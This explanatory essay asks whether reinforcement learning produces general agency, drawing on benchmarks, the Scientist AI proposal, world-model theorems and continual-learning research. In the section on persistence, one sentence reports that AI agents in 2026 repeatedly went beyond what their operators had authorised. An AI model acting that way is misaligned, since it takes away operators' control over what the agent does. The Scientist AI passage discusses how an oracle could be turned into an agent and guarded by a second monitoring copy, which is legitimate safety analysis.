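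*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested whether agents could answer the research questions behind unpublished papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two such projects, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. They do show that agents can run experiments and still fail to produce research that experts accept, a distinction that a single score would hide.

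METR's November update found similar weaknesses in judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has an answer that a program can easily check.

### Persistence and coherence

A general agent must also keep working towards the same goal. METR's idea of a long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals another problem that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes would understand. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

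An agent can fail at a task even if it has every skill the task requires. For example, it may know how to check a calculation but not do so in the middle of a long report. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) study how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a given goal. They estimate those abilities from subtasks and compare them with performance on the whole task. Most of the models tested performed worse than their estimated abilities suggested they could.

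*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) looks at whether an agent's failures are consistent. It separates error into bias, the part that repeats in every attempt, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. For a numerical answer, this gives:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a database contains 100 duplicate records and an agent counts them five times. If it answers 80 every time, its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. If it answers 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, its average is correct, so its error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. In the paper's experiments, failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in some settings but not others.

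An agent's incoherence can increase while the agent gets better. If its squared bias falls from 400 to 50 and its variance from 100 to 50, its total error falls by four-fifths, but its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. These findings are therefore consistent with agents improving at long tasks, but they suggest that such tasks require a kind of stability that an agent may lack even when it handles each part well.

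Some of that stability can come from the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol followed more coherent strategies in the ARC-AGI-3 games once it could see its earlier reasoning. Greater persistence also has a downside. In 2026, agents pursuing their assigned tasks repeatedly went beyond what their operators had authorised.

### Why these results don't isolate reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may explain only part of the growth in METR's time horizons and the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, because each new model may also have better pretraining, a better harness and more inference compute than the last.

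Pretraining has also improved. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published figures on how the perplexity of its pretrained models has improved over the years. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better prediction could give reinforcement learning a stronger starting point. Harnesses change too, since METR chooses a suitable one for each model it tests. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that the harness and reasoning effort can change scores substantially even when the weights stay the same. A different harness raised Astra's best score by 37 points, and raising its reasoning effort from none to maximum in the standard harness added 27.

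Inside access to a laboratory doesn't settle the matter either. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The company's internal index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of it.

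If METR is right, reinforcement learning is still not the only cause, because AI assistants can help researchers improve every stage of development. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning in detail because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Reinforcement learning could explain the acceleration that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics, but so could other changes, such as more code in pretraining or better programming tools. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built several generations of models on the same pretrained GPT-4o. If so, changes to pretraining can't explain the gains between those generations, but better harnesses, longer reasoning and other kinds of later training still could.

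A laboratory could measure the effect of reinforcement learning by saving copies of one model at several points during that training and testing each copy with the same harness and the same limit on inference compute. It would first have to teach the interface to a copy that had no reinforcement learning, so that badly formatted commands didn't hide its other abilities. Meta's charts for Muse Spark come closest to this experiment, but they don't show how the copies would do in ARC-AGI-3's games or as employees at Epoch.

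## Can general agency and general intelligence come apart?

A single convincing example of something with general agency but not general intelligence, or the reverse, would show that the two are different. People have proposed candidates for both cases, including an agent that succeeds only at what it has practised and an oracle that knows everything but never acts. The strongest evidence of a link is a mathematical proof that an agent able to reach enough different goals must have learned how its environment works.

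### An oracle that only answers questions

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They informally define it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries. They think the best models have reached the first two.

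One objection is that these models lack agency, since even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. The four authors reply that the Oracle of Delphi, "understood as a system that produces accurate answers only when queried", would be intelligent even though it never sets a goal or starts anything. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence.

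Readers of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, found this argument too hasty. Will Conner thinks it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively. The oracle example assumes, without argument, that it doesn't. Daniel Story objects to defining general intelligence by what humans can do and then dismissing some human abilities, such as control of the body, as inessential. His objection could extend to agency, because running a project for a month is also a cognitive task that humans do.

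The oracle lacks initiative, but general agency in the engineering sense doesn't require it. The agent that repaired DeepChem also waited for a user's complaint. So the oracle example shows at most that a system can be intelligent without having goals of its own.

An oracle that answered every question accurately could answer "Which command should I run next to fix this bug?" Someone who ran each command and reported the result back would end up with a working program. A perfect oracle could therefore supply all the knowledge a general agent needs, and would lack only a harness to run the commands and return the results.

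### An AI that explains without pursuing goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building something like this oracle, which they call Scientist AI. It is meant to understand the world without trying to change it. They propose it because they fear that people could lose control of very capable agents.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three components: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. On this account, a developer could in principle keep the intelligence and remove the rest. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another. An image classifier trained only to match its data has no such preference, but one that gives double weight to a particular category does. They argue that a language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed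 either, but that later training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, typically makes it so.

Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the observations and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. In the DeepChem case, someone might ask whether adding a certain line would correct the row count. Suppose the world model gives an 80% probability to the theory that the program never saves the new count, in which case the line would work 95% of the time. It gives 20% to the theory that the fault is elsewhere, in which case the line would work 10% of the time. The answer is then:

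0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

Given the theories, each question has only one correct number. Bengio and colleagues argue that this prevents the system from choosing an answer for its effect on the world. In practice, a neural network would only approximate the correct number, and they treat the resulting errors as an important problem for their research.

Bengio and colleagues also admit that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers with other software, and feeding the results back in. This is the same loop that turns the perfect oracle into a repair agent. They suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers. That would limit what people do with the system, but it would not remove the knowledge that makes the conversion possible.

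Scientist AI is a research plan, so it can't yet show that a system without goals would reach general intelligence. It does describe a coherent way for a system to be intelligent without acting as an agent, although a little extra software could make the system act as one.

Eric Drexler suggested another way to get the benefits of intelligence without a general agent. In his Comprehensive AI Services model, superintelligence consists of many systems that each do a particular kind of task. One might translate documents, another design circuits and a third check the designs for faults. Together they could do as wide a range of tasks as a person, or wider, although none pursues goals outside its own task.

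The difficulty is that people or software must coordinate the services, deciding which to use next and what to do when one fails. If people make these decisions, the collection has wide abilities but its agency still comes from people. If software makes them, it is planning towards a goal and acting by calling the services, so it would look much like a general agent with an unusually good set of tools.

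Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, go further and question whether researchers should think in terms of agents at all. They reserve full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves, probably only living things at present. They see the agency of language models as a "facade" over mathematical operations, and suggest that general intelligence might come from networks or physical systems with no central agent. But they describe research directions, not an existing system that is generally intelligent. Their stricter definition of agency also doesn't affect whether reinforcement learning can produce general agency in the engineering sense, because the repair agent fixes software whether or not its planning is a facade.

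### Choosing what to find out

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that general intelligence and general agency won't stay cleanly separated, because choosing what to compute, read or test is a kind of action. A system that makes these choices well can learn more than one that uses whatever information it is given.

Suppose a program has 1,024 versions, the newest is broken, and someone wants to know which version introduced the fault. An investigator who can choose what to test starts in the middle, rules out half of the remaining versions each time, and finishes in ten tests. A second investigator, who receives test results in random order, has to wait for both the last working version and the first broken one, which takes about 680 tests on average. Both reason perfectly from the results, but the second needs almost 70 times as many.

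Chai and Railton make a broader version of this argument. They think agency is central to how intelligence develops, because every action tests an expectation, and a surprising result exposes a mistake in the agent's model of the world. They argue that intelligence and agency had to evolve together in nature. Their example from AI is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers reported that it played better as they reduced human input.

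Bengio and colleagues give a partial answer. A system's probabilities can guide experiments without a reinforcement learning agent. In the search for the faulty version, it is enough to follow a simple rule and test the version whose result is hardest to predict. At the start, that is the middle one, which has a 50% chance of being broken. A person could ask Scientist AI for the probabilities, apply the rule, and run the test.

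Choosing informative tests still means choosing actions for a purpose, even if the purpose is only to reduce uncertainty. Gwern's argument therefore makes it unlikely that an efficient investigator could have no agency. But the ability to choose informative tests is much narrower than the ability to pursue any goal a user might set. A system can also learn the results of inquiry without doing any itself. Language models learned much of their science from books and papers by people who had chosen which experiments to run.

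### Success through coverage

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that agency can also exist without intelligence, and that AI is an example. On his account, AI systems succeed at tasks that a person would need intelligence to do, but have no intelligence themselves.

This account needs another explanation for the success, and one possibility is that training covered the tasks, as it did for the hypothetical Agent A, which had practised in every environment used to test it. But Agent A may lack general agency, which requires success in unfamiliar settings. An agent with general agency but not general intelligence would need training so broad that hardly anything a user could ask for would be unfamiliar.

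The extreme case is a look-up table that lists the right response to every possible situation. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the *Daily Nous* article, uses this old example to argue that no amount of good output proves intelligence. The table could pass any typed test, but only the people who wrote it would be intelligent. He thinks people should also look at how a system produces its answers, just as a shopper who knows realistic plastic fruit is being sold should look more closely at an apple.

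A real agent can't rely on a lookup table for long tasks. If the computer could return any of 1,000 different outputs after each command, a table for a 40-turn repair would need about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Golubev and colleagues' repair model has 72 billion weights, which take up about a trillion bits at the usual precision. The model therefore has to use the same knowledge in many different situations, including many that never came up in training.

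Maudlin replies that once an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how large it must be is a separate question, and he thinks language models have shown that it can be much smaller than the universe. But the compression matters if people use "intelligence" partly to mean handling new cases with knowledge gained from old ones. A model that repairs an unfamiliar library does at least some of this, which a table cannot do. The model may still fail when a task differs too much from its training, as the 8-billion-weight models did when they moved between household chores and laboratory work.

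A system that can do a very wide range of tasks may or may not count as intelligent, depending on the definition. Legg and Hutter would call it highly intelligent, while Chollet would give it little credit. Maudlin would first want to know what was happening inside it. If the system could do every task, no task could show which of them was right, and the disagreement would matter little to an employer.

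Coverage that wide would be strange, though, because someone would have had to anticipate everything. Developers can achieve only incomplete coverage, so the disagreement matters in practice. An agent that has learned separate solutions will fail abruptly outside its training, but one that has learned how its environments work may not.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent with wide enough competence must have learned how its environment works. By a world model they mean a set of probabilities: for each state of the environment and each action, the chance of ending up in each possible next state. They assume the following about the environment and the agent:

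- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent always has at least two actions available, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The agent makes the same choice whenever its goal and everything that has happened so far are the same.

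The proof also assumes that the agent is competent. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The proof makes no assumptions about how developers built or trained the agent.

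The proof works by offering the agent bets. Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. The researcher doesn't know this figure and can't look inside the robot, so she gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

1. Push the door 50 times and have it open at most r times.
2. Push the door 50 times and have it open more than r times.

The robot's first action commits it to one of the two bets. When r is 5, a competent robot bets on more than five openings, and when r is 30, it bets on 30 or fewer. The researcher raises r one step at a time until the robot switches. With r at 14, the chance of 14 or fewer openings is 45%, so the robot should still bet on more. With r at 15, the chance of 15 or fewer is 57%, so it should switch. The researcher divides 15 by 50 and gets 0.30. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, she recovers the whole world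 model from the robot's choices.

A less reliable robot might make the wrong bet when the odds are close. With a δ of 0.3, the switch could come at 14, 15 or 16, which gives an estimate between 28% and 32%. Richens and colleagues prove a general limit on the error, where P is the true probability:

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result. With the robot's first action, 50 pushes make a goal of depth 101. This table shows the largest possible error for the door:

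| Goal depth | Agent at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best | Agent at least 10% as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 points | 65 points |
| 101 | 6.8 points | 20 points |
| 1,001 | 2.2 points | 6.5 points |
| 10,001 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |

An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of achieving its goals must still have an accurate world model if it can maintain that level for long enough goals. But the model can be inaccurate about rare events. Suppose a command destroys a database once in 1,000 uses. If an agent has at least 90% of the best possible chance (δ = 0.1) on goals of depth 101, its estimate of that probability could still be off by almost 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the true value. The agent could therefore meet this standard of competence even if its world model gave the command no chance of destroying the database.

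Short-sighted agents don't need a world model. If every goal concerns only what happens immediately after the next action, the agent just has to know which action is best. Given two doors, it would choose the first whether they opened 30% and 20% of the time or 90% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that you can't infer anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect.

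They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The proof doesn't require the agent to be competent at every possible goal, because n of these either-or goals are enough. Richens and colleagues take this to mean that learning certain sets of simple tasks gives an agent enough knowledge, in principle, to do anything else in that environment. This is some of the best theoretical support for training on many tasks. But developers can't use it to determine whether the tasks they have built form such a set, or how much practice an agent would need.

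### Agents that gamble or can't see

Real agents often choose at random between options and rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, if the agent's chance of success is always more than half the best possible chance. Without this condition, an agent could meet the standard by flipping a coin between the two bets every time, and its choices would reveal nothing about its world model.

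Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Each goal offers a choice between only two sequences, such as the door opening on all r pushes or staying closed on all s pushes. The error then falls roughly as 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√n.

His proof covers even environments where every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. A good strategy for the bets in such an environment is to make the right first choice and then wander at random until enough pushes have happened. The agent needs to know the odds, but it may achieve its goal without realising it. Cifuentes warns that the theorem might fail if slow agents lost points. People who hire an agent usually care how long it takes, so the theorem's standard of competence is in one way easier to meet than theirs.

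### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem connects one kind of broad competence to knowledge of how an environment behaves. This is less than general intelligence on most definitions.

The theorem does not account for how much experience an agent has had. An agent that had pushed the door a million times and one that had worked out the mechanism after ten pushes would make the same bets and pass the same test. Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on this difference. The recovered model also covers only one environment, whose rules stay fixed. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, including knowledge of what causes what. General agency involves unfamiliar settings, so an agent could satisfy the theorem's assumptions in an online shop and fail in a simulated laboratory.

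The theorem also implies nothing about abstract reasoning. In the experiment's environment, the whole world model consists of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, many of them zero. An agent could know all of them without being able to prove a theorem or notice that two environments have the same structure.

Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's choices encode the probabilities. They don't claim that the agent uses these probabilities to plan, or anything deeper about what it knows. Their proof applies to any system that behaves competently, including Maudlin's look-up table. The researcher could offer the table the same bets and recover the same 30%. The theorem therefore can't settle Maudlin's dispute with people who judge intelligence by behaviour, because a world model in this sense is a fact about behaviour.

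People also use "world model" in other ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things researchers call world models. Chen and his co-authors require only that a system can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Anyone who thinks a world model must involve understanding won't count a table of accurate odds as one.

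Still, the theorem makes the two properties look closely related. A competent agent's choices contain a world model, and a system with an accurate world model can in principle work out a good plan for any well-defined goal. Each property could therefore be converted into the other, just as Scientist AI could be turned into an agent with a little extra software. In practice, turning a world model into a competent agent can be very hard. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess knows exactly which position every move will produce, but will still lose to a good player. The beginner can't yet find a good plan among an enormous number of possible ones, and training on complete games is a way to learn how.

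### One factor behind many benchmarks

Researchers can also look at whether the two properties occur together in existing models. The usual tool is factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain a large table of test scores. With two factors, the analysis treats each score like this:

score = a × general level + b × second factor + whatever is left over

Each model has its own general level and value for the second factor. Each test has its own a and b, which measure how strongly the factors affect scores on that test.

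Epoch AI applied this kind of analysis to benchmark scores in 2025. It found one dominant general factor, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. A second factor separated models that were strong on agentic tasks from models with other strengths. One would not expect this second factor if agency and intelligence were exactly the same. But the general factor was much more important, and one could take this as evidence that agency and intelligence are nearly the same.

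A strong general factor can appear even when two abilities compete. These six hypothetical models belong to three generations:

| Model | Exam questions | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first company | 30 | 20 |
| 2023, second company | 20 | 30 |
| 2024, first company | 60 | 50 |
| 2024, second company | 50 | 60 |
| 2025, first company | 90 | 80 |
| 2025, second company | 80 | 90 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.92, and a single general factor explains 96% of the variation. Yet within each year, the model that is better at exams is worse at agent tasks. The columns correlate because both companies improve everything from one year to the next. Similarly, foot size and vocabulary correlate among children because both grow with age.

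Model developers add pretraining data, compute, exam-style problems and agent environments all at once, so their models' scores should rise together whether or not the underlying abilities are related. The second factor may have a similar explanation. A company that sells coding agents will train its models for that work, so its models may stand out because of its business rather than because agency is a distinct ability.

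Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. If all models score zero for an ability, those scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with any others. An analysis of those models could find a single factor behind all their differences and still miss an ability that people consider essential to general intelligence.

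Experiments that change one ability and then measure another, like the transfer experiments on small models, avoid most of these problems. To test directly whether agency and intelligence are the same, researchers could give one copy of a large model much more training on long agent tasks, give another copy the same amount of extra training on abstract puzzles, and then test both copies on both kinds of task. If the two copies improved equally on both, it would be much harder to argue that agency and intelligence are separate abilities.

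## Can these agents learn what their training could not simulate?

Reinforcement learning requires an environment where an agent can attempt a task many times. A developer can restart a copy of the DeepChem library for each attempt, but nobody can rerun an election. An agent that runs a good campaign must have carried over skills from other practice or learned during the campaign. Today's agents can learn during a task only from what is in their context, because their weights stay fixed after release.

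### Checkable but not repeatable

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel tries to explain why agents have improved more slowly at using websites and desktop programs than at coding, even though a computer can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item or filed a tax return. He mentions some familiar reasons, such as a shortage of good visual material in pretraining. He thinks people overlook the need for tasks to be repeatable as well as checkable. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a code repository, but they can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of Slack and Gmail, though this takes a lot of work.

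From there he argues:

1. Models learn so little from each attempt that training takes a great many attempts.
2. Developers can provide that many only if they can simulate the task and restart it.
3. Nobody can do this for building a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected.
4. Agents must therefore learn such skills from a small amount of real experience.
5. Updating a model's weights works badly with so little data.

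The repair model needed about 300,000 rollouts. If each rollout were a year of running a company, an agent with 1,000 companies to practise on would need 300 years. GRPO would also be hard to apply to elections, because it learns by comparing several attempts at the same task and each election happens only once.

Training may soon be able to simulate computer use. Patel expects models that are good at coding to build faithful copies of applications. Businesses and elections are harder to simulate because their outcomes take months and depend on what other people decide.

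The fourth step holds only if practice on repeatable tasks doesn't carry over to tasks that can't be repeated, and the laboratories are betting that it will. Patel calls this an open question. His evidence against the bet is a remark by Amodei that models may do worse when given longer contexts than they were trained on, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into it. The remark is about text length, so training on longer texts might fix the problem.

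Some transfer from short tasks to long ones has probably happened already. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025), Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI considers how OpenAI trained Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. He infers from OpenAI's description that the model was trained on individual browsing and tool tasks, and that prompting and longer running times let it combine these skills in long projects. He uses this to argue that laboratories don't yet know how to reward a whole project. But his inference also implies that a model can do a longer piece of work than any it was trained on, provided it was trained on the parts.

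### Six months in one session

The optimists' main reply is that an agent can learn a job without changing its weights. Employees often take six months to become productive, so perhaps a model could become productive by keeping six months of work in its context. More reinforcement learning would make models better at using what they have read. Astra already works out the rules of unfamiliar games this way.

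Lambert defended a similar view in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025). It answered Patel's earlier complaint that models were mediocre at simple jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and did not improve with feedback as an employee would. Lasting improvement after deployment is called continual learning. Lambert thinks AI can progress without the human form of it, just as aircraft designers didn't need to build a bird. Human work takes a great deal of context, which he expects models to get from longer inputs and better memory features. If developers keep scaling these systems, he thinks the result will be indistinguishable from what people do.

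His reply is strongest for things a person could write down. A podcaster can tell a model once that jokes make poor clips, and the harness can include this note in the model's context every time. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, although the training method it sketches for this is untested.

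Patel doubts that notes can carry a skill. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to another beginner, who does the same. None would play well, however long the chain. A discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* contains a more abstract version of this objection. Context can only help a model choose among ideas that its weights can already represent, so a longer context does not help if the right idea is not among them.

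A frozen model isn't a complete beginner, though. Someone who plays the clarinet and the oboe could get a long way with another player's notes on the saxophone. How much a model can learn from notes therefore depends on how similar the new job is to its earlier training, and the transfer experiments on small models suggest that the two may need to be very similar.

### What six months would take up

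For every token in its context, a standard language model stores a block of numbers that it consults when it writes later tokens. This store is called the KV cache. Patel compares it with the weights of Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Each token adds 320 kilobytes to the cache, or about 2.6 million bits. The weights take up 16 bits each, and the model learned them from 15 trillion tokens:

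70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens = 0.075 bits per token

So a token in context takes up about 35 million times as much storage as a token of pretraining text does in the weights.

Suppose that an employee's reading and thinking come to 40,000 tokens a day. With Patel's figure for Llama, the cache would grow like this:

| Time on the job | Tokens | Size of the cache | Compared with the weights (140 GB) |
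|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40,000 | 13 GB | a tenth |
| 1 month | 1.2 million | 390 GB | 3 times |
| 6 months | 7.2 million | 2.4 TB | 17 times |
| 3 years | 44 million | 14 TB | 100 times |

A thousand customers can share one copy of the weights, but each needs a separate cache. A standard model also reads the whole cache for every token it writes, so the agent gets slower and more expensive as it gains experience.

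The ratio of 35 million overstates the problem in one way, because it compares storage rather than knowledge. As text, the 7.2 million tokens would fit in about 30 megabytes. The cache takes up more space so that the model can use them quickly. Developers can also shrink the cache by having the model consult only part of it, or by compacting older material. Compaction helped OpenAI's models in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a short note could hold everything that mattered about a game, but it is less clear what a short note about six months in an office should contain.

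Context windows would also have to grow. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* treats very long contexts as a possible route to continual learning, and reports that context lengths have grown 30-fold per year. At that rate, a window of 2 million tokens would reach 7.2 million in under five months. But Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026, lists windows of 1 to 2 million tokens for several current models and 2 million for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old Google flagship. The largest windows on sale had apparently stopped growing, perhaps because few customers would pay to fill them. Epoch AI also warns that very long contexts will be slow and expensive without much better hardware and algorithms.

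### A world bigger than any simulator

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, thinks the laboratories went wrong earlier. In "The Era of Experience" (2025), he and David Silver argued that AI systems will soon have learned most of what they can from human data. The systems will then have to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on the effects of their actions rather than on people's judgements. In July 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. He called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

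The two founders explain their reasons in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. They say this must be true because the world contains other agents that are just as complex. An agent's knowledge can therefore only be a rough approximation. It should fit the part of the world the agent is in now, so the agent has to learn again when it moves.

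On this view, building more environments can't replace learning on the job. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". He says a simulator is a small program that leaves out the wear in a robot's motors and the thoughts of the investors he was talking to. Javed adds that human experts have to decide what a simulator should contain. An engineer who wanted a drone to navigate by echo, like a bat, would first have to find someone who understood the problem well enough to simulate it.

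The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies have succeeded by training mostly in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it. This fairly describes the effort involved, but it implies that simulation can work for a task as messy as driving if a company is willing to make that effort. The same might be true of much office work, though less so of work that only one small firm needs.

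The hypothesis also doesn't show that the learning has to happen in the weights, since an agent can adapt to its surroundings in context. Javed responds with the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk at all, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains replace a lifelong assumption that has stopped being true. He thinks a useful agent must be able to revise its basic assumptions in this way, and that adding text to the context of a fixed network won't make this possible.

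### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Developers can easily update the weights of a deployed model, but training it on one new example can damage what the weights already store, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Companies avoid this by averaging over many users. According to Patel, the code editor Cursor updates its autocomplete model from more than 400 million requests a day, but the model learns the same thing from every request, which is what suggestions programmers accept. Javed accepts this as continual learning, but points out that a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with every other user.

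Networks also lose plasticity, meaning that after long training they gradually become worse at learning anything new. According to Sutton, this happens because a network develops useful features from the variety in its initial random weights, and ordinary training uses up that variety. His group's algorithm, continual backpropagation, keeps adding a few new units with random weights, and training then builds on the ones that turn out to help.

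To prevent forgetting, Sutton would also have the network learn a separate step size for each weight. Most step sizes would be tiny, so most weights would barely change when a new example arrived, while a few would change quickly. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" by such methods.

Nobody has shown this at the scale of a commercial language model. Javed doubts that a laboratory could apply the algorithms to an existing model, because a network has to learn its step sizes from the beginning. He also expects performance to get worse before it gets better. Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, and Javed says that current memory chips would use more power than that just to store the weights. Sutton, speaking to a venture capital firm about his own company, described what they have so far as "a vision and inklings".

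In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on Sutton*, Patel responds to an earlier version of these views. He agrees that continual learning is needed but thinks imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, so a language model could be a starting point for the agent Sutton wants. The experiments below rest on the same assumption.

Google researchers have tried redesigning the network to combine weights that change quickly with weights that change slowly, so that new information needn't overwrite old. A model built with this approach, called Nested Learning, outperformed standard models on several benchmarks. But Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the approach probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". The model had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests didn't cover learning new skills in real settings.

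### Moving a session into the weights

A model with a week of work at a company in its context can often do things there that it can't do without that context. On-policy self-distillation uses the model with the context as the teacher and the model without it as the student. The student attempts a task, the teacher computes the probability of each token in that attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

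Suppose the agent learned during the week that this company publishes its software with a script called "release" rather than the usual command. When someone asks the student to publish an update, it gives the script a probability of 20% and the usual command 80%. The teacher, with the week in its context, gives them 90% and 10%. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show that this amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward for each token:

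reward = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

The script gets log(0.9 / 0.2) = +1.50 and the usual command gets log(0.1 / 0.8) = −2.08. No verifier has to decide whether the update went well, and the student gets a signal at every token instead of one score at the end. This makes the method attractive for work that nobody can replay. But Patel notes that the signal loses much of its value once the student has made a serious mistake, because the teacher is then scoring steps along a path it would never have taken.

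Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher an expert's answer to each question. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a 7B Qwen model succeeded 42% of the time without these demonstrations and 100% with them. They then trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. With self-distillation, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary imitation of the experts, its performance on each skill dropped as soon as it started on the next.

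Self-distillation did much worse over a longer sequence. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, and compared GRPO with a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees feedback. At first, self-distillation raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, the self-distilled model's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. A version with a faster-changing teacher collapsed during the third stage and stayed near zero. The model trained with GRPO finished above its starting level in every category.

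These two results are compatible, because Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with imitation, while Wang and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning. Self-distillation may well forget less than imitation and more than reinforcement learning. But the results count against Patel's expectation that it would change a model only as much as necessary, as reinforcement learning tends to, since Wang and colleagues found that it moved the weights further than GRPO did. Because the student has a target at every token, it also copies the teacher's verbal habits and mistakes. The teacher is an updated copy of the student, so these mistakes can build up.

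When they trained on a single subject, the effects on other subjects were mixed. These are the percentages of correct answers, using a teacher that stayed fixed:

| Training | Competition mathematics | Hard science questions | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 62.9 | 81.6 |
| Programming, GRPO | 33.5 | 62.6 | 81.9 |
| Programming, self-distillation | 49.6 | 60.3 | 82.6 |
| Mathematics, GRPO | 44.7 | 62.8 | 80.8 |
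| Mathematics, self-distillation | 56.4 | 58.7 | 74.5 |
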